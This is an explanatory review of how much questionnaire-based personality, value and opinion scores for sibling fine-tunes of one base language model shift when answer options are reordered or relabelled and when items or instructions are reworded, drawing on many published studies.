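# How reliable are questionnaire comparisons between fine-tunes of one base model?

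## What are sibling fine-tunes, and how does a questionnaire score them?

A large language model is a neural network that takes text and assigns a probability to each token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. Developers train one in two phases. Pretraining fits the network to a very large body of text and produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives and does not reliably answer questions. Post-training is all later training. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on example responses to instructions. Preference training often comes next, using pairs of responses in which one is better than the other. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a common method for this. Sibling fine-tunes are models trained from the same base weights with different post-training.

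Since about 2022, researchers have given language models personality inventories, value surveys and opinion questions written for people, and have interpreted differences in the scores as differences in character. When the models are siblings, post-training is the natural explanation for a difference, but that inference is safe only if a score stays the same when nothing relevant changes. Language models react to details of a question that most people would hardly notice, such as whether the options are labelled with letters or numbers.

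### Four comparisons that look alike

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents a family of sibling fine-tunes from the Allen Institute for AI, whose data, code and intermediate checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) are public. The team trained the smaller base model, which has 7 billion parameters, on up to 5.9 trillion tokens in pretraining and roughly 150 billion more in two later stages. From that base they made a Think model that writes out its reasoning before answering, an Instruct model that answers directly, and a group of RL-Zero models that went straight from the base to reinforcement learning. The team deliberately put instruction data and reasoning traces into the middle stage of base training, so the base model's training included assistant-style text even before fine-tuning.

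*Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) defines siblings strictly, as models that share a parent in a tree where a pretrained model is the root and every other model has exactly one parent. It also assumes that no intermediate model is missing from the record. That assumption rarely holds for public collections, so questionnaire studies need a looser definition, in which siblings come from the same base weights and any number of training steps may separate them from that base.

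The loosest comparison is between independently released fine-tunes of one base, of which there are many. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, analysed 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the main public repository, but many of these are not fine-tunes. Of the eighteen direct children of one IBM Granite model, five were fine-tunes and the rest were quantizations, which are copies stored at lower numerical precision. Only 67% of the models had a model card, the document in which a developer describes the model, so researchers may have no account of how the other third were trained. Laufer and colleagues also found that siblings resemble each other more than they resemble their parent, but they measured licences, languages and other metadata, which don't show how the models answer a questionnaire.

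*Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?* (2025) lists 143 models in the family of Qwen 2.5-7B, a base model from Alibaba. Some are merges, made by averaging the weights of several parent models. The model with the most family connections is the Instruct model, not the base. Two "fine-tunes of Qwen 2.5-7B" may therefore also share a good deal of post-training.

Comparing a base model with its own instruct version is a parent–child comparison, and the usual mistake is picking the wrong parent. *Coopshift* (2026) matched 21 checkpoints across seven lineages, each with a base, an SFT and a further "aligned" release. For InternLM2, a Chinese model family, the obvious parent was internlm2-7b. But according to the model card, the SFT model descends from internlm2-base-7b, and additional pretraining separates internlm2-7b from internlm2-base-7b. Even with the right parent, the prompt format differs. In *Value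 Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) added the word "Response:" after each question when they queried base models. This was sensible, but it meant that the base models and their descendants did not receive the same text.

Comparing successive checkpoints of one training run further narrows the possible causes of a difference in scores. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) describes several such chains. The 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 goes from base to SFT, to DPO, to a round of reinforcement learning on checkable answers, to the final Instruct model. Zephyr-7B starts from Mistral's base model and passes through one SFT checkpoint. Neighbours in a chain differ by a single stage, so a change in score can be traced to that stage. But each stage has its own data and training method, and the comparison cannot separate their effects.

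To isolate the effect of training data, someone has to train variants on purpose, with one recipe and different data. Bhatia and colleagues did this with Llama-3-3B, a small Meta base model, which they fine-tuned on either WildChat (real conversations between people and a chatbot) or Alpaca (synthetic instructions). They then asked both variants open questions about immigration and had GPT-4o classify the replies. On WildChat, the average probability of a neutral reply rose by 0.38. On Alpaca, it rose by 0.01, while support for immigration rose by 0.15. The datasets probably differ in size as well as content, so the amount of training may not have been equal. The team also kept the preference data fixed and changed the algorithm. Support on climate questions then rose by 0.20 with one method, 0.01 with DPO and 0.27 with a third. *Personality Vector* (2025) also compared deliberately trained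 variants of one base, but with a questionnaire. The variants, each trained towards a chosen trait, differed significantly from the base on a personality inventory.

### What shared weights hold fixed

A Llama model and a Qwen model differ in architecture, pretraining text, size and much else, and any of these could affect a score. Comparing siblings is attractive because they have all of these in common, which narrows the possible causes of a score difference to whatever happened after the base model was finished.

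Four causes remain, and in most public comparisons they change together: the post-training data, the training method, the chat template and the system prompt. The chat template wraps the input in the special tokens and role markers that a given fine-tune is designed to receive. The system prompt is a standing instruction placed before the user's text. Some templates insert a default one if the researcher supplies none.

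No choice of template is neutral, because giving each sibling its own makes the inputs differ, while giving both the same one means at least one sibling works in a format it was not trained on. Ettinger and colleagues mention a case from the reinforcement learning literature in which fixing a prompt template raised benchmark accuracy more than the training under study did. There is no obvious reason personality scores would be immune to a similar effect. *From Prompts to Constructs*, Lin's (2027) review of psychological research on language models, lists the content of the system prompt, along with wording and length, among the confounds that can be mistaken for a real effect.

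### The questionnaires

Most personality studies of language models use the Big Five, which describes human personality along five dimensions: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness to experience. The two main inventories are the Big Five Inventory (BFI-44), which has 44 short statements such as "I see myself as someone who is talkative", and the IPIP-NEO, which has 300, or 60 per trait, such as "[I] prefer variety to routine". Both use Likert items, which are statements answered on an ordered scale, here from 1 to 5. The BFI scale runs from strong disagreement to strong agreement, and the IPIP-NEO scale from "very inaccurate" to "very accurate". The wording of the human questionnaire itself varies slightly between sources. *Self-assessment, Exhibition, and Recognition* (Wen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) gives one BFI answer as "Disagree a little", while PhenX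 Toolkit's *Personality Traits* gives it as "Disagree".

The psychologist Shalom Schwartz described a set of basic human values, including power, hedonism and self-direction. The version most used with language models has ten values. His Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ) measures them indirectly. Each item describes a person, and respondents rate how much that person is like them, usually on a six-point scale from "not like me at all" to "very much like me". In the 21-item version reproduced by GESIS, one self-direction item describes someone to whom "thinking up new ideas and being creative" is important.

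Questions in an opinion survey need not add up to a trait. Researchers compare a model's distribution of answers with that of a human group. OpinionQA (Santurkar and colleagues, 2023), for example, takes multiple-choice questions from the American Trends Panel, the Pew Research Center's standing survey of US adults. In *Survey Response Generation*, Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025) reran seven of the panel's questions on social and cultural change, each with five ordered options. They also used a simpler question about the 2016 presidential vote from another US survey, with the options "Clinton", "Trump" and "Non-voter".

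### Scoring a scale by hand

A trait score is the average of the answers to that trait's items. Some items are reverse-keyed, which means that agreement indicates less of the trait, so the scorer flips those answers before averaging. On a scale from 1 to 5, the flipped value is 6 minus the answer.

The BFI's extraversion items include "is talkative" and "tends to be quiet". If a model answers 4 to the first, the scorer records 4. If it answers 2 to the second, the scorer records 6 − 2 = 4, because the scoring key in *Self Report Measures for Love and Compassion Research* marks that item as reversed. The mean is 4, a fairly extraverted score. If the model had answered 4 to both items, the second answer would have become 2 and the mean would have been 3, the midpoint of the scale. Reverse scoring therefore gives some protection against a response bias, a tendency to choose one end of the scale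 regardless of the item's content.

The fewer items a scale has, the more one answer changes the score. BFI-44 measures extraversion with eight items, so a one-step change on one item moves the score by 0.125. The same change moves it by less than 0.02 on the IPIP-NEO, which has 60 items per trait, and by 0.5 on the BFI-10, which has two. Two answers that each differ by one step can therefore produce a gap of 0.25 between two siblings on the eight-item scale, which may sound like a modest difference in temperament.

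### Getting an answer out of the model

A person ticks a box. A language model produces probabilities over tokens, and the researcher has to turn them into a tick.

The simplest way to get an answer is to let the model write freely and then search its text for one of the listed options. The result then depends on the sampling temperature, which controls how random the choice of each token is, and some replies may contain no readable option. Constrained decoding ensures a valid answer by blocking every token that does not belong to a listed option. Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023) used this method for most of the models they tested in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*. For Google's PaLM models, they could read the probabilities directly, so they took the option the model gave the highest probability. They also put each item in a separate prompt so that earlier answers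 could not influence later ones, as they can when a model answers the whole questionnaire in one conversation.

A researcher can score option probabilities by recording the most likely option or by averaging the options, weighted by their probabilities. Recording the most likely option can make a small difference between siblings look large. Suppose one model gives the options 1 to 5 the probabilities 0.05, 0.10, 0.30, 0.35 and 0.20, and its sibling gives them 0.05, 0.10, 0.36, 0.30 and 0.19. Their most likely options are 4 and 3, but their weighted averages are 3.55 and 3.48.

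A model may open its reply with "My answer is", and the first token's probabilities are then a poor guide to the option it would name. To fix this, researchers can write that opening into the prompt and read the probabilities of the next token. Or they can use the open-ended format, in which the model answers in its own words and they classify the answer afterwards.

Ahnert and colleagues compared eight such methods on ten open-weight models, in 32 million simulated responses. They varied the layout of the options (full text or letters, original or reversed order) and measured agreement with Fleiss's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. For models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, a common size among public fine-tunes, first-token probabilities reached 0.23, constrained choice 0.49 and classified free text 0.54. For the largest models, the figures were 0.27, 0.74 and 0.76. The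 models were predicting the answers of described individuals, so the numbers may not carry over exactly to models answering for themselves. But two studies of the same siblings could disagree just because they extracted answers differently. Wen and colleagues had already noted in 2024 that published results for the same model disagreed, and attributed this partly to the variety of methods.

### Reliability and validity

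Reliability is the consistency of a measurement. Lin gives the example of a thermometer that can't be used to diagnose a fever because its readings for one healthy person jump between about 95°F and 103°F. Psychologists distinguish several forms of reliability. Test–retest reliability is stability when the same test is given again, parallel-forms reliability is agreement between equivalent versions of a test, and internal consistency is agreement among the items of one scale.

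Test–retest reliability is nearly useless on its own for language models. At temperature 0, a model always picks the most probable token, so repeating a prompt gives almost the same score and doesn't show how a small rewording would affect it. Parallel forms, which reword the questions, are a harder and more useful check.

Internal consistency also needs care, because measuring it requires variation between respondents and a single model is one respondent. Serapio-García and colleagues created this variation by combining 50 short biographies with five introductory phrases and five phrasings of the answer scale, which makes 1,250 prompts per item. Across the 18 models they tested, they found that reliability was better in larger and instruction-tuned models. But a high coefficient shows only that the items rise and fall together as the biography changes, not that the model's default score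 would stay about the same under a new phrasing.

A test is valid if it measures what it is meant to measure, and a reliable test can still be invalid. Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, gave eight open models two versions of the PVQ and two of the BFI. The two versions of each questionnaire ranked a model's values or traits in a similar order, with average rank correlations of 0.74 and 0.77. The team then ranked the same values and traits by the probability each model gave to candidate replies to real users' questions, and the correlation with the questionnaires fell to between 0.11 and 0.31. A ranking of five traits is a coarse measure, and fixed candidate replies are not free conversation. But people's questionnaire profiles did predict which of those replies they identified with, so the replies alone don't explain the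 mismatch. Individual items can also lack validity. One of the PVQ's three power portraits describes a man who considers it important to be rich, and *RECSM Working Paper Number 9* objects that wealth may be a source of power but is not power itself.

Reliability comes first, because an unreliable score cannot be a valid measure of anything. Suppose sibling A scores 4.0 on extraversion and sibling B scores 3.6. A researcher then reverses the order of the answer options, changes nothing else, and gets 3.5 for A and 3.7 for B. If both scores had dropped by the same amount, the gap would have stayed the same. Instead it changed sign, so "A is more extraverted than B" is true only for the original option order. Before asking which part of post-training caused a reported difference, a researcher needs to know whether the gap between the siblings is larger than the change produced by re-asking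 the questions in an equivalent way.

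## How far do scores move when answer options are reordered or relabelled?

"Reversing the options" can mean several things, and one kind of reversal may change a model's answers when the others don't. For example, a Likert item's options might run from 1 = disagree strongly to 5 = agree strongly. A researcher can print the same list in reverse order, or keep the wording in place and reverse the numbers, so that 5 means strong disagreement. Many studies do both at once by keeping the numbers running from 1 to 5 and reversing the wording beside them. Replacing the digits with letters is a separate change that does not affect the options' order or meaning.

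| Version | Listed first | Listed last |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 = disagree strongly | 5 = agree strongly |
| List order reversed | 5 = agree strongly | 1 = disagree strongly |
| Number meaning reversed | 5 = disagree strongly | 1 = agree strongly |
| Both reversed | 1 = agree strongly | 5 = disagree strongly |
| New labels | A = disagree strongly | E = agree strongly |

A model with a position preference tends to choose the option at a certain place in the list, while a model with a label preference tends to choose a certain symbol, such as "1" or "B", wherever it appears. Suppose one model always chooses the first option and another always answers "1". If "1" means "strongly disagree" and is listed first, both models strongly disagree. Reversing only the list order switches the first model to "strongly agree", and reversing only the meanings of the numbers switches the second. The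 most common kind of reversal changes both the order and the meanings, so both models switch. It can therefore reveal that a model has one of these preferences, but not which one.

Survey methodologists noticed the distinction long ago. *Does Response Scale Format Affect the Answering of Personality Scales?*, a study of people answering Big Five items, treated the direction of the scale and whether the numbers matched that direction as separate questions. Lin attributes language models' preference for early and late options to how much weight their attention mechanism gives to tokens in different positions. These preferences differ from a habit of choosing one end of the scale wherever it is printed, which *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026) models alongside the trait itself.

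### ChatGPT and Llama 2 on a personality inventory

An early and much-discussed test came from Gupta, Song and Anumanchipalli (2023), in *Self-Assessment Tests are Unreliable Measures of LLM Personality*. They gave the 300-item IPIP-NEO to ChatGPT and to the three chat versions of Meta's Llama 2, with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. The temperature was 0.01, so there was almost no randomness in the answers. They borrowed three prompt templates from three earlier papers and changed only the scales, so that each had five points:

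- Prompt 1 gives the statement, then lettered options from "(A). Very Accurate" to "(E). Very Inaccurate".
- Prompt 2 gives numbered options from "1 = Very much like me" to "5 = Not like me at all", then the statement.
- Prompt 3 has no list. It asks for a number from 1 to 5, "with 1 being agree and 5 being disagree".

Their first experiment compared the three prompts unmodified. ChatGPT's extraversion scores were 4.57, 3.22 and 2.47. For each trait and each pair of prompts, the team compared the two sets of 60 item scores using a Mann–Whitney U test, which checks whether one set tends to be higher than the other without assuming a bell-shaped distribution. That makes 15 tests per model, and about one would be significant at the 5% level by chance. All 15 were significant for the 13B Llama, as were 11 each for the 7B and 70B. The prompts differ in wording and layout as well as in labels,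 so this experiment cannot isolate the effect of the labels.

The second experiment reversed the answer scale in each prompt. In Prompt 1, the letters stayed in place and the wording moved, so "(A)" now meant "very inaccurate". Prompt 3 had no list to reorder, so only the meaning of the numbers changed. Of another 15 tests per model, 13 were significant for the 7B Llama, 11 for the 13B and 8 for the 70B. Over both experiments, 29 of ChatGPT's 30 tests were significant.

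But the paper describes the second experiment's tests as comparisons among the three reversed prompts. These tests therefore repeat the first experiment on reversed scales and do not compare any prompt with its own reversal. The paper also gives a grid of p-values for each model, covering every pair of the six prompts. In ChatGPT's grid, almost all differences were significant.

This table gives the reversed score minus the original score for each trait, calculated from the published means because a p-value does not show how far a score moved.

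| Model | Prompt | Openness | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Neuroticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 1 | −0.45 | −0.30 | −0.55 | +0.21 | −0.25 |
| | 2 | +0.36 | +0.32 | +0.50 | +0.27 | +0.55 |
| | 3 | +1.03 | +1.00 | +1.13 | +0.54 | +1.03 |
| Llama 2 70B | 1 | +0.11 | +0.11 | −0.06 | +0.53 | +0.07 |
| | 2 | +0.25 | +0.80 | +0.38 | +0.39 | +0.19 |
| | 3 | −0.53 | −0.26 | −0.46 | −0.69 | −0.63 |
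| Llama 2 13B | 1 | −0.02 | +0.12 | −0.01 | +0.35 | +0.20 |
| | 2 | +1.70 | +1.12 | +0.73 | −0.12 | +1.08 |
| | 3 | −1.36 | −0.90 | −1.04 | −1.19 | −1.49 |
| Llama 2 7B | 1 | −0.48 | −0.56 | −0.78 | −0.38 | −1.25 |
| | 2 | +0.02 | +0.26 | +0.15 | +0.02 | +0.32 |
| | 3 | +1.24 | +2.17 | +2.33 | +0.76 | +2.12 |

Reversal moves scores by an average of 0.64 points on a five-point scale, ignoring sign. Agreeableness moves least (0.45) and neuroticism most (0.77), with the other three traits between 0.63 and 0.68. The shift varies more by prompt than by trait, averaging 0.34 under Prompt 1, 0.48 under Prompt 2 and 1.10 under Prompt 3, where only the meaning of the numbers changed.

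Under Prompt 3, ChatGPT's five means on the reversed scale were close to 6 minus its original means. The reversed-scale means were 3.60, 3.53, 3.60, 3.22 and 3.55, and subtracting the original means from 6 gives 3.43, 3.47, 3.53, 3.32 and 3.48. This pattern would appear if the model kept giving the same digits whatever they stood for, or if the scoring script failed to realign the digits. The means alone aren't enough to determine which happened.

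For comparisons between models, the direction of the changes in the table is a bigger problem than their size. Under Prompt 3, the 13B Llama's scores fall on every trait and the 7B's rise on every trait. The 13B scores 1.95 points higher than the 7B on extraversion with the original scale, but 1.42 points lower with the reversed one. Meta pretrained each size separately, so these two are not fine-tunes of one base model, and all four models are now old.

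### How much people's scores move

Robie, Meade and colleagues (2022), in *Effects of Response Option Order on Likert-Type Psychometric Properties and Reactions*, randomly assigned 1,198 university students to one of four versions of a 60-item personality inventory. The options ran from disagreement to agreement, from agreement to disagreement, in either direction, chosen at random for each item, or in a completely random order. They found that option order had little or no effect on scale means or on the distribution of answers to single items. Only the version with completely random order stood out, and it differed in signs of careless responding.

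In the ten earlier studies they reviewed, nearly all the reported differences in means were between 0.04 and 0.18 standard deviations. The exception, 0.66, came from a study with only 102 participants. If people's trait scores have a standard deviation of about 0.7 points, which is plausible for a five-point inventory, then 0.18 standard deviations is about 0.13 points. The average shift in the table above is roughly five times that.

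However, option order can have some effect on people too. *Testing the Impact of Variations in Administration on the Kessler Psychological Distress* found no effect of option order on total scores on a distress questionnaire. But the estimated rate of "very high distress", meaning a score of 30 or more, was about 40% lower with the options in ascending order, though the confidence interval only just reached no difference. A shift too small to see in the average can still move some respondents across a cut-off and change their diagnosis.

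### An inverted depression inventory

Cut-offs also matter in an experiment by Schelb, Garcia and colleagues (2025). *R.U.Psycho?*, the paper that reports it, introduces a software package for running questionnaires on language models. The team used the Beck Depression Inventory, which has 21 questions with four options each, numbered 0 to 3 from least to most depressed. In the inverted version, the first question opens with "0. I am so sad and unhappy that I can't stand it" and ends with "3. I do not feel sad". This reverses both the order of the options and the meaning of the numbers. The team then subtracted each answer to the inverted version from 3 to put both versions on one scale.

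The study tested three models and told each to answer as a named person, such as Ms. Kim or Mr. Olson. It collected 5,250 answers per model in each version, enough for 250 complete questionnaires.

- Llama 3.1 70B scored as moderately depressed with the standard order. Its score fell significantly with the inverted order, into a different severity band.
- GPT-4o mini scored in the range of a mild mood disturbance, and it also fell significantly and changed band.
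- Qwen 2.5 72B scored as normal, and its score rose slightly.

A bias towards late options or high numbers raises the depression score in the standard version and lowers it in the inverted version. The results for Llama and GPT-4o mini fit such a bias. Qwen's small rise fits a weak bias the other way, but Qwen may instead have learned from the standard inventory in training to give 0 as the healthy answer. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because position and number changed together. But it does show that Gupta and colleagues' result was not limited to the chat models of 2023, and that reversing the options can raise one model's score and lower another's on a questionnaire whose scores carry clinical labels.

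### Separating the label from the position

Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, changed option labels and positions separately. They used a forced choice between two scenarios rather than a questionnaire. In each scenario, a self-driving car with failed brakes kills one group and spares another. Takemoto had earlier given such scenarios to language models and reported preferences like those of people, such as a preference for saving more lives.

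Oh and Demberg reproduced Takemoto's result for the 7B Llama 2 chat model, then changed the option labels from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)". Almost every preference reversed, and the model nearly always answered "(B)" or gave no valid answer.

A model that always picks the same label should show no preferences. It appeared to have them here because the original code built scenarios that put certain attributes under one label far more often than the other. For example, the choice that saved more people appeared as Case 1 about 6,300 times and as Case 2 about 2,100 times, so a model that habitually answers "Case 1" appears to favour saving more people. A questionnaire that always prints agreement at the same end of the list has the same flaw.

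The team rebuilt the scenarios so that each attribute appeared equally often under both labels, and tested more models. These included two fine-tunes of one base model, the SFT and DPO versions of OLMo (an earlier model from the makers of Olmo 3). The SFT version answered "Case 2" in 99% of 50,000 scenarios and the DPO version in 96%. Most of their measured preferences on the balanced scenarios were close to zero, but models that answer "Case 2" almost every time give hardly any information about what they prefer, so this is not evidence of moral neutrality.

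Oh and Demberg counted how often four other models changed their chosen scenario after each alteration. A model that responded only to content would score zero for every alteration.

| Model | Labels swapped, scenarios in place | Scenarios swapped, labels in place | "Case 1/2" changed to "(A)/(B)" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B chat | 65% | 52% | 53% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 10% | 78% | 38% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 39% | 43% | 36% |
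| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 37% | 19% | 20% |

The Mistral results fit a preference for position better than the label preference that Oh and Demberg infer. A model that preferred the label "Case 2" would follow it to the other scenario when the labels were swapped, but Mistral changed its choice in only 10% of cases. When the scenarios traded places, it changed its choice in 78% of cases, as a model would if it kept choosing the same position in the list. The 70B Llama changed its choice more often when the labels were swapped than when the scenarios were.

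Part of that disturbance may come from the unusual order of a list that puts "Case 2" before "Case 1". Oh and Demberg also ran scenarios with an obvious answer, where one option killed people and the other spared them. The 8B Llama 3 was right 97% of the time with "(A)" listed before "(B)", but only 48% of the time with "(B)" first, which is no better than guessing. The 70B model fell from 98% to 79%. So a question with swapped labels is not equivalent to the original if the model has rarely seen the new layout. The flip rates are also somewhat inflated because the team sampled at a temperature of 0.6, so some choices would have changed even if the same prompt had been repeated.

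### Siblings, and the newest tests

The most relevant test for fine-tunes of one base model is in an appendix to *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (Williams, Weeber and colleagues, 2026). The paper studies OpinionGPT, a set of adapters for Microsoft's small Phi-3-mini-Instruct model. An adapter is a small set of extra weights trained on top of a model whose own weights stay fixed. Each adapter learned from one group's Reddit posts, such as those of Germans, conservatives or women. The team gave ten of these adapters 193 questions from the World Values Survey, drew 500 answers to each, and reversed the answer scale for half of those answers. They converted all answers to a common scale from 0 to 1.

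Reversing the answer options moved each adapter's mean answer by 0.13 to 0.30, more than the largest gap between any two adapters within either order (about 0.1).

The order of the options also determined which adapter scored higher. In the original order, the liberal adapter averaged 0.46 and the Middle Eastern one 0.52. With the scale flipped, they averaged 0.32 and 0.25. Averaging the two orders puts both at about 0.39 and shrinks the spread across all ten adapters from about 0.1 to about 0.04, so more than half of the apparent spread in a single order came from the order itself. A mean over 193 unrelated questions is a good check on where in the list the answers fall, but it doesn't measure an opinion on anything, and single questions may separate the adapters better.

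Williams and colleagues think the effect comes from the shared model rather than the adapters, because it was just as strong when they used the model without adapters and asked it to play each group. That may explain why the effect exists, but not why its size varies. Scores moved by 0.13 to 0.30 with the adapters, and by a narrower range of 0.17 to 0.23 with the role-play versions. Fine-tuning seems to have strengthened an inherited tendency in some adapters and weakened it in others, and researchers can mistake that kind of difference between fine-tunes for a difference in opinion.

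*Stance Drift* (October 2026) found a more reassuring result. Its overall measure went from 0.570 to 0.584 when the survey options ran from disagreement to agreement instead of the reverse. Position did affect the underlying answers somewhat, so part of this stability may come from shifts that cancel out in the total. Few option-order tests of the frontier models released in 2026 have been published. Larger models were steadier in Oh and Demberg's experiment, so there is some reason to expect smaller effects in the newest ones. However, most public fine-tunes start from small models like those tested here.

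### What averaging both orders leaves behind

The usual remedy is to ask every question with the options in both orders and average the answers, as Williams and colleagues did for their main results. This helps, but it does not recover the answer the model would have given if option order had no effect.

Suppose a fine-tune picks the first option listed 30% of the time and otherwise answers 4 based on the item's content. Its expected score is 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 1 = 3.1 when 1 is listed first and 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 5 = 4.3 when 5 is listed first, for an average of 3.7. A second fine-tune that always answers 4 based on the content scores 4.0 in both orders. After averaging, their scores still differ by 0.3, even though their content-based answers are the same.

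If the content answer is *c* and the model picks the first option with probability *p*, the average score over both orders is (1 − *p*)*c* + 3*p*. Averaging removes the bias towards whichever option comes first, but it still leaves the score closer to the midpoint, 3, than *c* is, by *p* times the distance between *c* and 3.

The same pull toward 3 can also make a real difference look smaller. If two fine-tunes would answer 4 and 3 based on content alone, but both follow the same habit 30% of the time, their averages are 3.7 and 3.0, and the one-point gap shrinks to 0.7.

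If the habit really is this simple, the two separate scores are enough to undo the pull. They differ by 4*p*, so a difference of 1.2 gives *p* = 0.3, and solving for *c* returns 4. The worst-affected OpinionGPT adapter has an order effect of exactly this size, 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1. But the calculation assumes *p* is the same for every item. Oh and Demberg suspect that models default to one label when they cannot make a judgement, in which case *p* would be highest on the items where the model has no clear answer, and a corrected score would be only an estimate. It is safer to report each sibling's score in both orders and compare how far each sibling moves. If reversing the options moves one sibling much more than the other, averaging the two orders can itself create a difference between the siblings.

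## How far do scores move when instructions or items are reworded?

A researcher can test both natural orders of a five-point scale, but not every possible wording. There are hundreds of ways to rephrase "is talkative" or the instruction above it, so a test of rewording can only try a sample, and the result depends partly on how much the new versions differ from the original. A researcher can also negate an item, change the order of the questions, or leave earlier conversation in view. These changes have different effects, and a model's scores may be stable under one but not another.

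### The instruction

Huang, Jiao and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Reliability of Psychological Scales on Large Language Models*, gave the BFI to GPT-3.5-Turbo in 2,500 settings, covering every combination of five instructions, five phrasings of the items, ten languages, five kinds of option label and two option orders. The instructions came from earlier papers, and switching between them had little effect. For every trait, the average score under each instruction was within 0.14 points of the average under the other four.

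Rewording affected small open models much more strongly. In *The Unsampled Truth*, Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026) tested 13 instruction-tuned models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on the BFI and the Short Dark Triad, a 27-item questionnaire about manipulativeness, narcissism and psychopathy. They told each model to answer as one of five people, such as a 28-year-old who likes street photography and yoga. They also wrote five versions each of the person's description, the instruction, the item and the option symbols, which gave 3,125 possible prompts per item. Only the choice of person should affect the answer, so they counted any effect of these variations as a prompt artifact.

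They recorded the probability of every option and measured how far apart two sets of probabilities were with the 1-Wasserstein distance, the average number of scale steps that probability has to move to turn one set into the other. If one prompt puts all the probability on 3 and another splits it evenly between 3 and 4, the distance is 0.5. Between prompts meant to be equivalent, the average distance on the BFI ranged from 0.50 steps for the 3B Ministral to 1.05 for the smallest Qwen3. Answers shifted less in larger Llama and Qwen models than in smaller ones, but in the Ministral and Gemma families they shifted least in the smallest model. These shifts are on single items, and some will cancel when a scorer averages the items in a scale.

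To separate artifacts from the intended effect, Schwager and colleagues measured how much the total variation across the 3,125 prompts falls when comparing only prompts that share a version of one component. That drop is the component's share. The artifact share is the sum of the four artifact components' shares divided by the sum of all five. For example, if the choice of person explains 20% of the variation and the four artifact components together explain 40%, the artifact share is 40/60, or 67%.

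On the BFI, the artifact share was above one half for most models and most items. On the Short Dark Triad, the median item had an artifact share of 80% or more in most models. In almost every model, changing the instruction or the option symbols moved answers more than rewording the item or the personal description did. Qwen models were especially sensitive to instructions, and Llama models to symbols. The components also interacted, and a large part of the variation can't be attributed to any one of them alone.

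These shares depend on the strength of the intended effect, which may have been weak. It's hard to tell from a description of someone's hobbies whether they are anxious, and a vaguer description raises the artifact share even if the prompt effects stay the same. The five instructions also aren't perfectly equivalent. One contains an example question about liking to spend time with others, which is nearly an extraversion item, and another reminds the model to answer in line with its description. A person might react to those differences too, but nobody would expect them to answer differently because the options had Roman rather than Arabic numerals.

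The design is easy to apply to sibling fine-tunes. If the siblings replaced the five described people, the same calculation would give the share of variation that comes from post-training.

### The wording of the items

For GPT-3.5-Turbo, rewording the items changed scores more than rewording the instruction. One of Huang and colleagues' five item phrasings put extraversion 0.26 points above the average of the others, and another put it 0.29 below. The two phrasings therefore differ by about 0.44 points, even though each average covers 500 settings.

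Ma, Zhang and Weng (2026), in *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models*, compared questionnaires with two other methods. One used an open-ended format, and GPT-4.1-mini scored the replies. The other, their own, derives scores from the model's internal activations, the numbers its layers compute while it processes text. They reworded the items of a 50-item and a 120-item Big Five questionnaire in ten ways each. All scores ran from 0 to 100, and the table shows their standard deviations across the ten versions.

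| Model | Trait | 50 items | 120 items | Open-ended | Activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Openness | 6.4 | 3.7 | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| | Conscientiousness | 7.2 | 5.3 | 2.5 | 0.7 |
| | Extraversion | 10.5 | 12.8 | 15.3 | 2.5 |
| | Agreeableness | 5.9 | 4.2 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| | Neuroticism | 18.1 | 9.0 | 2.9 | 0.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | Openness | 5.8 | 3.4 | 1.9 | 0.7 |
| | Conscientiousness | 6.9 | 5.2 | 1.9 | 0.5 |
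| | Extraversion | 9.8 | 7.1 | 4.4 | 1.3 |
| | Agreeableness | 5.1 | 2.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| | Neuroticism | 10.4 | 8.9 | 3.1 | 1.1 |

Converted from a 0–100 scale to a 1–5 Likert scale, the standard deviation averages about 0.34 points for the 50-item questionnaire and about 0.25 for the 120-item one. The longer questionnaire was steadier, as its length would suggest. Qwen's neuroticism score on the short questionnaire has a standard deviation of 0.72 points, which is roughly how much people differ from one another on such a trait. Adding an instruction to answer as a consistent character, without changing the items, caused somewhat smaller shifts.

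Some of the movement in scores reflects changes in meaning. For "I have a vivid imagination", one rewrite was "I often find myself thinking in images rather than just words", and a person could easily agree with the first and disagree with the second. The open-ended versions differed even more, because they used new questions instead of rewrites. Their scores were still steadier for nine of the ten combinations of model and trait. The exception, Qwen's extraversion, had one of the largest standard deviations in the table.

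The activation method, called PVNI, works as follows for each trait:

1. Prompt the model to show the trait strongly, then to avoid it. Have the judge score both sets of replies.
2. Average the activations in each condition. The difference between the two averages defines a direction for the trait.
3. Prompt the model neutrally and find how far along that direction its average activation lies, from 0 (avoiding the trait) to 1 (showing it strongly).
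4. Take the score at the same fraction of the distance between the two judged scores.

Its small standard deviations show that it is consistent, but not that it measures personality better. The result also depends on how well each model plays the two extremes. Suppose two siblings both sit 70% of the way along the direction, and both score 95 when told to be agreeable. If one scores 10 when told to be disagreeable and the other, which follows that instruction less fully, scores 30, their results are 69.5 and 75.5. The six-point difference comes entirely from how fully each model follows the instruction to be disagreeable.

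### Negated items

In *You don't need a personality test to know these models are unreliable* (2023), Shu, Zhang and colleagues asked 17 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, to answer "Yes" or "No" to 693 statements from 39 questionnaires. They then reversed each statement in two ways, by inserting a word such as "not" and by rephrasing it without a negative word. A consistent model should switch its answer, but most of the models had low consistency.

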